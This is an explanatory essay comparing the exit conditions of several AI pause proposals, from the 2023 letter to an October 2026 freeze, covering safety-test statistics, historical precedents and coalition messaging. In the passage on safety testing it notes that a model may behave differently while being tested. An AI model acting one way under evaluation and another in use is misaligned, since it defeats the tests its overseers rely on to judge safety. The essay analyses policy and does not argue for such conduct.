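PauseAI's proposal is a detailed policy document, and its column is the only one without a gap. The 2025 statement is one sentence long. The 2023 letter was clearer about what would stop than about what would end the pause. The October protesters named three conditions for ending the freeze but did not make clear what companies would have to stop doing.

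The calls also differ in how many companies they would affect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called its demand specific because it concerned "a very small pool of actors", the few labs able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. A freeze on all AI development would affect every firm that builds an AI product, including small start-ups, and any of them could oppose it.

### When would each pause end?

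The table compares the exit conditions in four cases, each set six months into a pause. If the 2023 letter is read as asking only for a six-month pause, training resumes in all four. The table therefore uses the longer reading, in which labs wait for protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Case | 2023 letter | PauseAI | 2025 statement | October 2026 freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
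| Congress passes a strict safety-testing law with nothing on jobs | Ends only if the tests prove enough | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Experts agree that a system is safe, but most of the public objects | Ends | Depends on governments | Continues | Continues |
| Congress enacts an AI dividend without safety rules | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues, with one condition met |
| The United States acts and China does not | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends |

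### A safety-testing law with nothing on jobs

If a law required independent testers to examine every frontier model before release and block any that failed, the freeze demanded in October would still continue. Congress would have regulated AI, but the freeze's other conditions would be unmet because the public would have no new say and nobody would have received a share of the profits. Marchers worried about extinction might feel they had won, but the law would not yet have given anything to those worried about layoffs.

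Whether the law ended the 2023 pause would depend on how much the tests could prove. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by catching it once, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 clean trials, that limit is:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

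A model with that clean record could still fail up to 1,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day, so it would be hard to call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The record is even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently during testing.

PauseAI's pause would continue even if Congress required safety tests, partly because the group does not think tests are enough and partly because an American law would give other countries no control over the system. The prohibition proposed in 2025 would also continue, because a majority in Congress for safety tests would not mean that most of the public supports superintelligence. The tests might eventually supply some of the evidence scientists need to agree that it can be developed safely.

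### A system that experts approve and the public rejects

If a new technique convinced nearly every expert that people could control a particular system, but 60% of the public still didn't want it, companies could resume training under the 2023 letter, which called for the labs and outside experts to write and audit the protocols. The 2025 prohibition would stay in force solely because it demands public buy-in.

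It is harder to tell what PauseAI's condition of democratic control would require. In *Pause World*, Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, imagines a treaty overseen by a body like the United Nations, with democratic governments providing the oversight and negotiating with the less democratic ones. Elmore thinks even a treaty between the United States and China alone would better represent the world's people. That is plausible, because a few companies make most of the decisions now, but Chinese citizens can't vote their government out.

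On this view, people influence the pause through governments. The 60% would not prolong it by themselves, but if enough governments agreed with them, those governments could use the veto over deployment that PauseAI added in April 2026.

The October freeze would continue because expert agreement is not one of its conditions and Congress has done nothing. If Congress had already passed a law and paid a dividend, the freeze might still continue, depending on whether "a say" meant a hearing or a veto. People who testified against a system that went on sale anyway would have had a say only if a hearing was enough.

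### A dividend without safety rules

If Congress taxed AI companies and paid every resident $1,000 a year, the three pauses proposed earlier would continue, because people would know no more about how to control AI. The payments might make superintelligence more popular, which would help meet the 2025 statement's condition of public buy-in but not its condition of scientific consensus.

The October freeze would also continue, because a tax and a payment are not what most people mean by regulating AI, and they don't give the public a say. But if Congress then passed a privacy law for chatbots and held a month of public hearings, it would meet all three conditions in the usual summary of the demand, and companies could train and release an untested system.

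Irreplaceable would surely object, because its plan also calls for a law against dangerous AI, but that is not one of the three conditions.

### The United States acts and China does not

In the last case, the United States meets all three October conditions and includes strict safety rules in its law. China keeps training new models, and researchers still can't guarantee control of a superintelligence. The October freeze still ends, because none of its conditions depends on another country. American companies then resume work under the new rules.

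PauseAI's pause would continue as long as researchers had not met its safety condition. PauseAI wants a treaty to make the pause worldwide, and it cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The CFC treaty is the more useful precedent because it gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. An AI treaty could do the same with chips. But manufacturers soon found substitutes for CFCs, while governments have no harmless substitute for superintelligence.

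The 2023 argument that rivals could not catch up in six months does not support a pause that lasts until safety protocols exist. The Future of Life Institute also argued that nobody "wins" by launching an AI system that may be uncontrollable. That argument will persuade only people who already think the system would be hard to control. The 2025 statement does not mention particular countries, so its prohibition would stay in place.

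None of the four calls treats a rival's refusal as a reason to lift the pause. But Stop the AI Race wants each company to promise to stop only if every other major lab does too, so the promise would not bind a company if a rival refused.

### Safety conditions and political conditions

The 2023 pause and the October freeze can end at different times because their conditions concern different things. Whether people can control an AI system depends on how the system works, and no vote in Congress can change that. Whether the public has a say and a share depends on laws and institutions, and no discovery about neural networks can change that. There are four possible combinations:

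| | Congress has met the October conditions | Congress has not met them |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Both pauses end | The 2023 pause ends; the October freeze continues |
| The system is unsafe | The October freeze ends; the 2023 pause continues | Both pauses continue |

People who fear extinction will think releasing an unsafe system is a much worse mistake than freezing a safe one, because nobody could undo the release. Those who fear for their jobs may not think freezing a safe system is a mistake at all, because an obedient AI could still replace its owner's staff, and its obedience would make the owner more powerful.

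PauseAI and the 2025 statement each set a safety condition and a political condition for allowing development. Under either proposal, companies could not build a system that experts knew to be unsafe, and even a safe system could remain blocked if the political condition was not met.

The organisers' choice of precedents reflects the same difference. For October, Irreplaceable chose the nuclear freeze, a mass movement. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute chose the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, leading researchers and government experts ruled out certain experiments and designed rules for the rest, without a public vote.

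The public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded a say in recombinant DNA research. In July 1976, two weeks after the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, the city council halted the riskier kinds of this research in the city, which affected Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents, most of them laypeople, who heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977.

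The Cambridge example shows that a political condition can be met fairly quickly, even when added to a safety condition. But the Cambridge board had to answer only one question for one city, and the council was ready to act on its advice, whereas the October protesters want a say over all uses of AI in a country of 340 million people.

Safety conditions also involve a political choice. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Aviation regulators, for example, decided that failures that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. A safety condition for AI would need a similar decision, and there is no obvious reason why only engineers should make it.

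### Jobs in the earlier calls, extinction in October's

The four calls have more in common in their reasons than in their conditions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute raised concerns about both job losses and loss of control, and PauseAI has demanded democratic control since before Irreplaceable existed.

Irreplaceable relied heavily on warnings of extinction. Its walkout page quotes seven people from AI companies and the Senate, and none of the quotations mentions jobs, electricity or privacy. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Irreplaceable makes its complaints about jobs, climate and surveillance in its own words, further down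 the page.

The risk of extinction was therefore much of the argument for starting the freeze, but the usual summary of the conditions for ending it barely mentions that risk. A student who walked out because of Gao's warning would presumably want to know that AI was under control before companies resumed work.

Both campaigns also want people to have advanced AI eventually. The letter calls for "a long AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems and society has time to adapt. Irreplaceable hopes for AI that "speeds up science, and benefits all of us".

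### A wider coalition with a less definite demand

Campaigners disagree about which concern should come first. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* recommends targeting the ways the AI industry works against ordinary people's interests, and helping workers organise. It argues that since the 2024 election, people across the political spectrum have increasingly agreed that working people's economic interests are the key to building power. This approach suits the October conditions on public control and shared benefits, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to train.

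*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for starting with consent. It says that companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will reach everyone, and that the public never agreed to this. It cites a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down law in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and argues that in each case one side was organised and the public was not.

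People can accept this argument without believing that AI might kill them, so it could attract many more supporters. But it is about who should decide, so the public might be given a say and still approve something dangerous.

Evan Greer of Fight for the Future demanded strict regulation that holds companies accountable "for the harm they've already done, while also preventing future harm". Regulation can address both because a legislature can pass a different rule for each harm. A pause is a single measure, so it is harder to address every complaint with one.

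People can also support a narrow demand for a mix of reasons. Sloan came out in support of the "simplicity and clarity" of Stop the AI Race's objective, but gave several reasons for wanting a pause: AI is powerful, nobody really understands how it operates, and its effects on the economy and human psychology are very hard to plan around. The marchers didn't have to agree on which of these mattered most, because they were all asking the companies for the same promise.

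The nuclear freeze campaign did this on a far larger scale. It grew out of left-wing anti-war and antinuclear groups but, as Lovely describes, it sought support from both parties and ran education campaigns to reach people outside its base. Admirals and pacifists joined for different reasons, but they all feared nuclear war, and a halt to new weapons addressed that fear.

The complaints about AI have less in common than those of the nuclear campaigners, and a halt to training would do little about some of them, such as data centres' use of water. An AI coalition therefore probably has to give up more clarity to gain members than the nuclear campaigners did. Lovely suggests a common fear by calling the AI companies' race the "Obsoleting Project", an attempt to replace people with machines. That could cover both losing a job and losing control of the future, but not concerns about water use.

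Some people who worry about extinction hesitate to march with groups whose views they don't share. *You should come to the AI protest* concedes that they will hear speeches and chants they wouldn't endorse, but argues that if they stay at home to avoid the noise, "the noise is all that's left". Those who attend may well change some minds by talking to other marchers, but they are less likely to change a demand the organisers have already published.

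Combining the two kinds of condition would also make a pause harder to end. Say that researchers have an even chance of meeting a safety condition by 2030, and that Congress has an even chance of meeting the political ones. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both happen is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Campaigners who want the longest possible pause may welcome that, but it would make the demand less appealing to anyone who mainly wants time to write good rules. One solution is to apply the conditions at different stages. Companies could resume training once they met the safety condition, but could not sell the new models until Congress had met the political conditions. PauseAI's proposal already separates permission to train a model from permission to release it.

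### Do the two messages compete?

Research only partly shows how the public would respond to a joint campaign. The 2025 experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence that warnings of extinction do not drive out concern about immediate harms. But participants read headlines of one kind or the other, whereas a joint campaign would show people both. The results also concern how worried people were, not whether they would support a pause.

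PauseAI's organisers reported that people who came to their February march because of present harms also ended up supporting a pause, which suggests the two messages can reinforce each other. However, people who choose to attend a march are not a representative sample of the public.

A direct test would divide people at random into four groups. One would read about jobs, one about extinction, one about both and one about neither, and researchers would then ask everyone whether they supported a pause. Imagine that support is 40% with neither message, 48% after the message about jobs and 46% after the one about extinction. If the two effects simply add up, support among people who read both should be:

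40% + 8% + 6% = 54%

An actual figure lower than the expected one would suggest that the messages compete, and a higher one that they reinforce each other. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points, so the researchers could easily miss a modest effect. Reducing it to five points would take about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.
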